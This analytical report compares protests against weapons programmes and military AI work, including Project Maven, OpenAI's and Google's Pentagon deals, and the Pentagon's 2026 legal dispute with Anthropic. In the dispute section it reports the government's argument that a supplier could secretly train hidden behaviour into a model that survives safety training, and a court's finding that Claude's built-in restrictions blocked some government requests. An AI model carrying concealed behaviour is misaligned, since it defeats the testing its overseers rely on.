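An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it, sometimes decades after a war has ended. In the early 1990s mines were killing and maiming thousands of people a year, many of them civilians in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. Campaigners formed an international coalition in 1992. Canada then invited sympathetic governments to negotiate a ban outside the usual disarmament talks, where a single country could block agreement. The resulting treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members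 have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

Many soldiers also doubted that the mines were worth keeping. In 1996 Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and 14 other retired officers published a letter telling President Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. Clinton refused to sign the treaty because the Pentagon wanted mines to defend South Korea. Russia and China did not join either.

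The campaigners deserve much of the credit for the treaty. Armies had used these mines for generations, yet most of the world's governments agreed within five years to ban them. But few of the European countries that signed in 1997 expected to be invaded.

Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode are as dangerous to civilians as mines. More than 100 countries have joined a 2008 treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China have not. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced that it would stop making them. Protesters had demonstrated outside its headquarters in Rhode Island, and some investors refused to hold its shares. The company cited falling orders and the political difficulty of getting approval for foreign sales. The Pentagon had not bought the weapon for its own use in years, and the Obama administration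 had just blocked a transfer to Saudi Arabia over civilian deaths in Yemen.

The US government therefore had no pressing reason to protect Textron. A large Pentagon order would probably have kept the production line open despite the protests. The United States also kept its stockpile of cluster munitions and began sending some to Ukraine in 2023.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made these weapons seem more useful. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia. The Finnish parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, so the government faced little backlash. Landmines were no less cruel than when the treaty was agreed in 1997, but these governments now had a use for them. Norway also borders Russia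 and chose to stay in the landmine treaty, so fear of Russia did not make withdrawal inevitable.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares these six cases with the four from the United States in which weapons work continued: nuclear testing, napalm, the university laboratories and the nuclear build-up that the freeze movement opposed. The last two rows cover military AI. Military value here means what officials believed it to be at the time, and most of the entries are matters of judgement.

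| Programme | Military value | Substitute | Visible harm near voters | Officials divided | Rivals' conduct | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Low | Nuclear weapons | Some, from a chemical weapon | Yes | Soviet Union continued secretly | Ended, 1969 | Yes |
| Sentinel | Disputed | Threat of nuclear retaliation | Feared, in suburbs | Yes | Soviet Union had a small system | Moved, then cut to one site | About 30 years |
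| Neutron bomb | Moderate | Older nuclear shells | Feared, in Europe | Yes | Soviet Union deployed SS-20s | Deferred, 1978 | Production began after 1981, but never deployed in Europe |
| Semipalatinsk | High until the late 1980s | Arctic test site | High | Yes | United States kept testing | Closed, 1991 | Yes |
| Landmines | Low for most signatories | Other mines, artillery | Mostly in poor countries | Yes | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Treaty ban, 1997 | Five European states left |
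| Cluster munitions | Moderate | Other bombs and shells | Mostly abroad | Yes | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Treaty ban, 2008 | One state left |
| Nuclear testing | High | Underground tests | High, from fallout | Somewhat | Soviet Union accepted the same limits | Moved underground, 1963 | Underground tests until 1992 |
| Napalm | Moderate | Other bombs | Little | Little | Little influence | New supplier, 1969 | Production continued |
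| University laboratories | High | Sites off campus | Little | Little | Soviet missile programme | Two left their universities | Yes |
| Nuclear build-up | High | None | Feared | Somewhat | Soviet build-up | Continued | Until cuts after 1987 |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Remotely piloted drones | Little so far | Over reliability | China and Russia are developing them | Continuing | Not yet known |
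| AI targeting | High | Human analysts, who are slower | Little so far | Over reliability | China is developing it | Continuing | Not yet known |

Governments mostly gave up what they could replace or did not badly want. This was true even when the programme itself continued. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because it could test them underground, and MIT could give up its missile laboratory because the laboratory could do the same work nearby. The nuclear build-up had no obvious substitute, and a movement with majority support in the polls failed to stop it.

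Officials also disagreed much more often about the programmes that governments stopped or cut back. Laird did not want biological weapons, Carter disliked the neutron bomb, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, supported the protesters' demands over Semipalatinsk. Protest gave these officials a reason to act and allies outside the government. Few officials of comparable rank wanted to stop Trident or to abandon napalm during the Vietnam War.

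When weapons work causes harm close to home, governments seem more likely to move it than to stop it. They moved the Sentinel sites out of the suburbs, nuclear tests underground and Soviet testing towards the Arctic. Such moves can still take a good deal of time and money, and the dispute over Sentinel's sites gave opponents in Congress a new opportunity to challenge the programme.

Rivals' conduct did not always decide whether governments gave up a weapon. The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and most of Europe banned landmines although Russia did not. But the withdrawals from the landmine ban since 2025 suggest that restraint is fragile when a rival has not agreed to it. It can last for decades if a government sees little use for the weapon, as the United States has with biological weapons, but it can end within months if the government comes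 to fear a neighbour.

None of these governments closed a major weapons design laboratory because of protest. Fort Detrick came closest, but the Army kept part of it. So even the strongest cases against the prediction are better evidence that the public can stop a weapon than that it can close the laboratory that developed it.

### Weaknesses of the comparison

Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each of the first five columns after the programme's name, from military value to rivals' conduct, had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. The columns also overlap, because a weapon with a good substitute is worth less to the army that has it.

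The sample is also biased towards famous cases. Historians have little to write about when a government quietly drops a programme because it expects trouble, or ignores a small protest. The public has more influence than the table suggests if quiet retreats are common, and less if ignored protests are. Most of the cases also come from one country during the Cold War, and several involve the same people. For example, John Foster, the Pentagon research chief who helped MIT's missile laboratory survive, also helped to put Sentinel near the cities.

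The judgements of military value are the most serious problem. Officials who have just given up a weapon have good reason to say it was never much use. A fair assessment would have to rely on what officials wrote before the decision, and they often disagreed, as the military chiefs and Laird did over biological weapons. The comparison would be circular if "low value" only meant that a government had given something up. The landmine withdrawals are useful here because the threat from Russia rose before the governments changed their policy.

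### Where military AI fits

AI targeting looks most like the work of MIT's missile laboratory, because it is one component of a larger system, is valuable to the military, and can be developed almost anywhere. American forces already use it in war. More human analysts could do the same job, but they cannot search drone footage as quickly. Officers have doubts about the software's reliability, though most want better software rather than none. If the investigation of the Minab school strike blames AI, more officials may turn against the software, but pressure from voters may be weaker because the people who died there were not American voters.

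Autonomous weapons are harder to classify because the category is so broad. A remotely piloted drone can do many of the same jobs as long as its operator can reach it by radio. An enemy can jam that signal, which is one reason armies want drones that can finish an attack on their own. Armies will probably find autonomy harder to give up as jamming improves.

The landmine precedent makes campaigners more likely to win a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than a ban on all autonomous weapons. A landmine is already a crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it attacks. A drone that hunts individual people through a town would raise the same objection, and an army could often replace it with one that a person controls. An interceptor that shoots down incoming missiles threatens far fewer civilians, and no human operator could react fast enough to replace it. Countries that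 feared a neighbour would join a ban on weapons that target people later than others and leave it sooner. The laboratories could keep most of their contracts under such a ban.

Sentinel is the more encouraging precedent for opponents who live near a laboratory or a computing centre. Residents of Ypsilanti Township have complained mainly about water, noise and land, much as people in the Chicago suburbs complained about property values and accidents. But the scientists who helped those suburbs could also argue that the missiles would not work, and many government advisers agreed. Without a similar argument that the technology would not work, a successful local campaign would probably just move the computers to another town.

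## Staff, customer and academic protests against military AI since 2018

Opponents of military AI have mostly put pressure on universities and companies, which are easier to hurt than a defence ministry. Since 2018, researchers have threatened to stop collaborating with AI laboratories, employees to stop working for them, and customers to stop buying from them.

### KAIST and Hanwha, 2018

In February 2018 KAIST, a state-run South Korean university, opened a defence AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems and announced that it was joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* (Park, 2018) lists the centre's four main tasks as a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a flight-training system and a way of tracking objects.

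That April, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, organised a boycott by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people in the field. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its research projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces their letter in full.

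The South Korean government could not replace the goodwill of foreign scientists by paying for a laboratory. KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul, made the promise within days, and the researchers ended the boycott on 9 April.

KAIST gave up little by making the promise. The researchers had not asked it to close the centre or stop working with Hanwha, and the university said during the boycott that it would keep working with the company. The researchers also did not define meaningful human control or ask for inspections in their letter.

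The centre seems to have survived. KAIST still included it in a list of research centres in July 2025, but the entry names a cell biologist as director, evidently by mistake. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the centre was doing by then.

KAIST's other military work is easier to trace. Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Begins Development of 'Swarm Unmanned Surface Vehicle Technology'* that KAIST and Hanwha Systems had joined a 19 billion won government project, due to finish in 2024, to develop swarms of unmanned boats that could carry out combat missions. In May 2023 the South Korean army opened a research centre on the KAIST campus, the first military organisation inside a civilian research institution in the country, according to KED Global's *S.Korean Army opens Future & Innovation Research Center at KAIST* (2023). Two months later another Hanwha company opened a laboratory there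 for self-driving military vehicles, according to Asia Economy's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

None of this proves that KAIST broke its promise, because a person could still decide when those boats open fire. The researchers got the promise they asked for, and it left the university free to do a great deal of military AI research.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

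Google employees wanted the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to find objects in drone footage. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war", and a dozen then resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). They were threatening to withhold their labour when good AI engineers were scarce.

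On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She said the backlash had been bad for Google, according to Android Authority. The contract was thought to be worth only about $15 million, though it might have grown to $250 million. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

More than 100 companies had attended a Maven industry event the previous October (Fortune, 2018), so the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives to Google. Google's employees argued in their letter that the involvement of Microsoft and Amazon did not make the work "any less risky for Google" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2018). This risk to the company's reputation was a good reason for Google to leave, but it gave no reason to expect Maven to stop.

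Several companies did the work after Google left. Palantir became Maven's main industry partner, and Anduril had a contract by March 2019, according to Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019). Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who now investigates technology companies, found contracts worth $30 million to Microsoft and $20 million to Amazon. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* describes the work as identifying objects in aerial footage. Both were subcontractors to ECS Federal, Google's former partner on Maven. The link is indirect, because their subcontracts do not mention Maven, although others under the ECS deals do, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

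In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson questions the common claim that Palantir and Anduril took over from Google, because public records do not show what Microsoft and Amazon did afterwards. However the work was divided, the Pentagon found willing suppliers, as it had when Dow stopped making napalm.

Google's departure from Project Maven set back the Pentagon's efforts to develop military AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), which does not estimate the delay. But in May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System, the software that came out of the project, to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By March 2026 every combatant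 command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

A Pentagon official told a conference that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Another official said the system had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an assessment of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using the system matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000 people.

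Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the change with a colleague, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Employees had won the promise only as a company policy, so Google could change it without asking them.

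### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, 2026

On 27 February 2026, soon after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified military systems. This time customers led the reaction. Many ChatGPT users said they were moving to Anthropic's Claude, which rose to the top of the app store. Landymore's *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* reports that removals of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300 per cent, or to almost four times the earlier number. It gives neither the starting number nor the period, so readers cannot tell how many customers OpenAI lost or whether they came back.

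About three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, while Landymore put the number at about 50. They objected to surveillance and autonomous weapons and called on OpenAI's employees to quit, but some had come mainly because of concerns about data centres, billionaires or the risk of human extinction. Several had no ChatGPT subscription to cancel because they already preferred Claude.

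OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had been rushed and later apologised that it looked "sloppy and opportunistic". On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, he said the company was changing it to explicitly prohibit the use of its AI to spy on Americans. Landymore pointed out that his statement did not mention autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintained that the agreement did not allow its models to power fully autonomous weapons, but a protester told Local News Matters (2026) that nothing in it seemed as strict as Anthropic's limits.

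Customers therefore changed the contract within days, but OpenAI kept it. Money alone does not explain why, because OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, less than 1 per cent of the $25 billion a year that Platformer reported as the company's revenue. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government more than the income. It also said that the military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because its adversaries were adopting them.

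An OpenAI researcher defended the company's deal with the Pentagon in a personal essay on Windows on Theory, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The researcher would have preferred OpenAI to stay out of weapons and spying, but saw the deal as a chance to set a standard against mass surveillance. The deal barred the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models for domestic mass surveillance, even by analysing personal data that anyone can buy. OpenAI would also not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for the time being.

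The researcher thought the contract's wording mattered less than the safeguards OpenAI could build into its models and the engineers it could place with the military. The safeguards would not have to be perfect, because spying on a whole population takes a huge number of requests, and blocking many of them could be enough to make the spying fail. But the researcher warned that it was too early to know whether any of this would work.

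This argument is reasonable for surveillance, but it does not apply to targeting, where one missed error can kill people. The researcher accepted that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, called this "a very heavy burden", and wanted extensive testing first. By September, troops were already using ChatGPT with Maven.

The researcher also acknowledged that OpenAI gave up little under the rule against directing autonomous weapons. A drone that has to keep working when its radio link is jammed must carry its own AI, so a large model in a distant data centre was never likely to fly one. Protesters using the slogan "No killer robots" were therefore opposing a use that OpenAI could easily renounce.

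### Google's classified agreement, April 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The agreement includes a statement that the Pentagon should not use them for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But according to experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to respect those limits. Google cannot veto lawful uses and must adjust its safety settings if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thought these terms gave the government more freedom than OpenAI's did, though he noted that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract.

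More than 600 employees, many of them from DeepMind, signed a letter asking Pichai to reject all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Common Dreams. They asked for much more than OpenAI's customers had won because employees cannot check whether limits are respected on a classified network they cannot see. The letter eventually had about 1,000 signatures. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

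In 2018 about one in 20 employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the Maven letter. By 2026 the workforce had roughly doubled, and only about one in 200 signed. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff, and that companies now hoped AI might replace engineers. That makes companies less afraid of threats to resign. She also said that Google had closed its internal social network and many mailing lists after Maven, which made organising harder. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the agreement.

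Google's interests had also changed. The contract it gave up in 2018 was small, but in 2026 it reportedly hoped to add $6 billion in AI deals by 2027. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms from the Pentagon, and Anthropic's treatment had shown what could happen to a company that refused. Even the staff of 2018 might have lost this dispute, so it is hard to say how much the weaker position of the 2026 staff mattered.

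### Why the work continued

| Protest | Main demand | What protesters could withhold | What they won | Military work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | No weapons without meaningful human control | Scientific cooperation | A promise | Continued at KAIST |
| Google, 2018 | Leave Project Maven | Labour | Google's exit, and a pledge that lasted until 2025 | Continued with other suppliers |
| OpenAI, 2026 | No surveillance or autonomous weapons | Subscriptions | Stricter wording on surveillance | Continued at OpenAI |
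| Google, 2026 | Reject classified work | Labour | No change to the agreement | Continued at Google |

Protesters can change a company's decision because the company has to weigh one contract against its staff, customers and reputation. The Pentagon only needs another adequate supplier willing to take the contract to keep the work going. One company's refusal can even make the contract more attractive to the others, because they face less competition for it. OpenAI made its deal soon after Anthropic refused.

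Replacing a supplier still takes time. The Maven Smart System used only Anthropic's language models when the Pentagon fell out with the company. According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply "turn on a few other models" because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Moving most of the classified work to other models took until September, even though several companies were willing to help. A company can therefore cause the military real trouble for some months if no other company's models are already connected.

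### If all the leading companies refused together

In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff asked their executives in a letter to "stand together" and refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Landymore reports that nearly 1,000 people signed. On the day OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, unions and campaign groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company published a second letter, asking those companies to reject the Pentagon's demands as well.

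If every leading AI company had refused, the Pentagon's easiest response would have been to accept the two limits. The limits would have had little effect on its weapons, since large language models are badly suited to flying drones, and most other military uses could have continued. A joint refusal would be most likely to succeed if its demand were narrow, as it was in the KAIST boycott.

A refusal to do any military work would be more serious, but it would not shut Maven down. Palantir would still run the software, and other AI models would still pick out objects in drone footage. Analysts would lose the language models that let them question the system in ordinary English and look for patterns in thousands of detections. CSIS cites an anonymous official's estimate that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold increase. If those gains multiply,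 targeting is now fifty times faster than before Maven, and would still be ten times faster without the language models.

The Pentagon could partly replace the language models with published ones that anyone can download and run, including some from OpenAI and Nvidia. A company cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, though those copies become outdated. The Pentagon could also pay Palantir or Anduril to train new models, which would take skilled researchers and a great deal of computing power. It has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build government-owned data centres for contractors to operate. According to Harper, an official said the Pentagon needs these centres because it cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones.

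It would also be hard for the companies to keep refusing. The first to give in would have the whole military market for advanced models to itself, so the temptation would grow with the number of companies that refused. An explicit agreement between competitors to refuse might also break antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city government paid them more. AI companies could argue that they were acting on principle rather than for money, but they would be taking a legal risk.

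The government could also try to force the companies to cooperate. In February 2026 defence officials threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some control over private industry. Forcing companies to cooperate would be more visible than quietly changing suppliers and, judging by the Demand Progress poll, probably less popular.

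## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that wants targeting software usually has to keep the companies that write it in business, so protecting the capability often means protecting the laboratory. In 2026, however, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic even though it was using the company's Claude models in its most secret systems.

### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the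 military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Amodei argued that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. Better models might remove his objection to autonomous weapons, but his objection to surveillance would last until Congress changed the law. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another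 supplier.

### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

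The Act lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. President Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators. Anthropic's case would have been more unusual, because the Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to change the terms of use. A court would have had to decide whether the power to demand goods includes the power to remove a seller's conditions. The government's position would have been even weaker if it had wanted Anthropic to retrain the model. No court ruled on this, because the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week, according to the legal analysis site Lawfare.

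The two threats were hard to reconcile, because using the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. They make more sense as two ways of pressuring a supplier.

Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Defense Department's new name. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic would have to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

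Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos and Sandia, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. The penalty on Anthropic therefore briefly interrupted work at other laboratories. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

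### Two laws and two courts

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
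| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August | The Pentagon won by two votes to one, 25 September |

The California judge, Rita Lin, had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. By August the government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael had written after Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that the company could do neither, because it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

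Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The government's remaining justification was distrust of Anthropic itself, which Michael's memo based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had not given it a fair hearing first. She added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

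In April, the appeals court had already declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The D.C. Circuit's final ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found ample support for the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The Pentagon therefore could not be certain that Claude would perform when needed. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon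 had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about regulating AI.

The two courts interpreted much the same history differently. One of the refusals was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude in 2025. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in the operation abroad. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

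These look like small misunderstandings, but a commander might still worry about the next one. The wording of the 2018 Act probably helped the government too, since it can cover suppliers that are not adversaries. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements suggest that it had other threats in mind. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" in May and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

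The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, which is much less than Hegseth had announced. In the California case, government lawyers conceded that the designation at issue there did not stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

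### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting a rehearing. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan, though the three best-known members it names, Susan Rice, Jake Sullivan and Avril Haines, all held their top posts under Democratic presidents. The former officials called the security finding a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the punishment on social media before starting any formal process.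 They pointed out that no other court can review designations under the 2018 Act, so the ruling governs how the Pentagon may treat every defence contractor.

Before the September ruling, Anthropic's supporters filed 15 briefs with the appeals court, while the Pentagon's supporters filed one. Those backing Anthropic included retired officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon won despite this broad opposition among experts.

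Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

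### The government's case

The best argument for the Pentagon is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but they cannot remove Amodei. The political scientist Amy Zegart makes this argument in *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War?* (2026), a collection of short essays by Langlotz, Zegart and colleagues. She compares Anthropic to a company that makes one component of the F-35 fighter and demands a veto over how the aircraft is used in combat. She also argues that a strict rule about human control could be dangerous if the military had to intercept an incoming nuclear missile faster than a person could react.

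Michael had a practical version of the same worry. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No general would want to depend on such a call in an emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier that the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

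The F-35 comparison is persuasive about control, but it doesn't justify punishing a company. If a component maker refused the Air Force's terms, the Air Force would normally buy the part elsewhere rather than call the company a potential saboteur. The missile example is also less persuasive than it seems, because a ban on *lethal* autonomous warfare might not cover shooting down an unmanned missile.

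The Pentagon also argued that a supplier able to alter its models is a risk. Its original claim about secret access to installed models failed in California, but its lawyers made a better argument that Anthropic could quietly train its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it. Testing might miss this. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that behaviour deliberately hidden in a model can survive standard safety training.

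However, every AI company could do the same, so the argument depends on whether Anthropic is more likely to. Anthropic has a motive, because it objects more strongly on moral grounds to some military uses than its competitors do. But it put those objections in a contract and argued for them openly, which a saboteur would not normally do. The argument also weakens the government's explanation of its decision because, as Lin observed, signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed the danger of secret tampering.

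### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that a company may decline to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. A manufacturer that knows its product's weaknesses is often the right one to warn against particular uses, and Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were partly about such weaknesses. Anthropic did not claim a right to Pentagon contracts. It had offered an orderly exit, so the Pentagon could have had full control of the AI it used by changing suppliers.

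The company's other argument was that the government had punished it for speaking. The timing is good evidence for this. Anthropic had the same two limits the whole time the Pentagon was praising its work and giving it security clearances, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties the day after Amodei's statement and attacked the company's ideology as well as its terms. The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being penalised, and that the penalties came only after it refused the contract term. Both explanations fit the timing, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same statement.

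The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, uses that Anthropic had ruled out (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military for the time being. The Pentagon was protecting its authority to decide on these uses, including its freedom to change its position later.

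### Critics who accept the principle but reject the penalty

Many critics of the designation agree with the Pentagon about who should decide military strategy. In the Stanford collection, Curt Langlotz, a professor of radiology, writes that private companies shouldn't determine it, but that the government shouldn't threaten a company's existence because its leaders have different values. Lawfare also saw some real concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but criticised Hegseth's actions.

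On this view, the Pentagon should have ended the contract and bought from someone else. That would have protected the government's authority over military decisions without frightening other firms. This position seems the most reasonable, though it is easier to hold when there are several good suppliers. If only one company had a model the military badly needed, the Pentagon would have to accept its terms, do without the model or force the company to comply. Congress could reduce the conflict by writing the limits into law, as Senator Slotkin's bill would, so that neither a company nor a defence secretary had the final say.

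### What the dispute means for the prediction

Anthropic counted as an AI weapons laboratory because the military had used Claude to identify targets. The government then did it more harm than protesters have done to any of its competitors, while the military continued the work under agreements with OpenAI, Google and others. The dispute is strong evidence against the general prediction that governments protect laboratories, but it is consistent with the narrower prediction that they protect the capability that laboratories provide.

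The dispute is an imperfect test because the public was not attacking Anthropic. In the March 2026 poll for Demand Progress, a small majority opposed letting the government compel unrestricted military access to AI, which was close to Anthropic's position. The dispute therefore cannot show how far the government would go to protect an obedient supplier from public backlash. It does suggest that a laboratory has to accept the government's terms to count on any protection. A company whose staff or customers demand limits now has to consider that adopting them could harm it more than ignoring them.

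Even then, the government kept Claude for a transition period, and in April it was talking with Anthropic about Mythos, the company's new model for defensive cybersecurity. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun to use Mythos. The appeals court had refused to suspend the 2018 Act designation days earlier. A laboratory apparently has some protection, even from a government that is trying to punish it, if it has a capability the government cannot easily replace.

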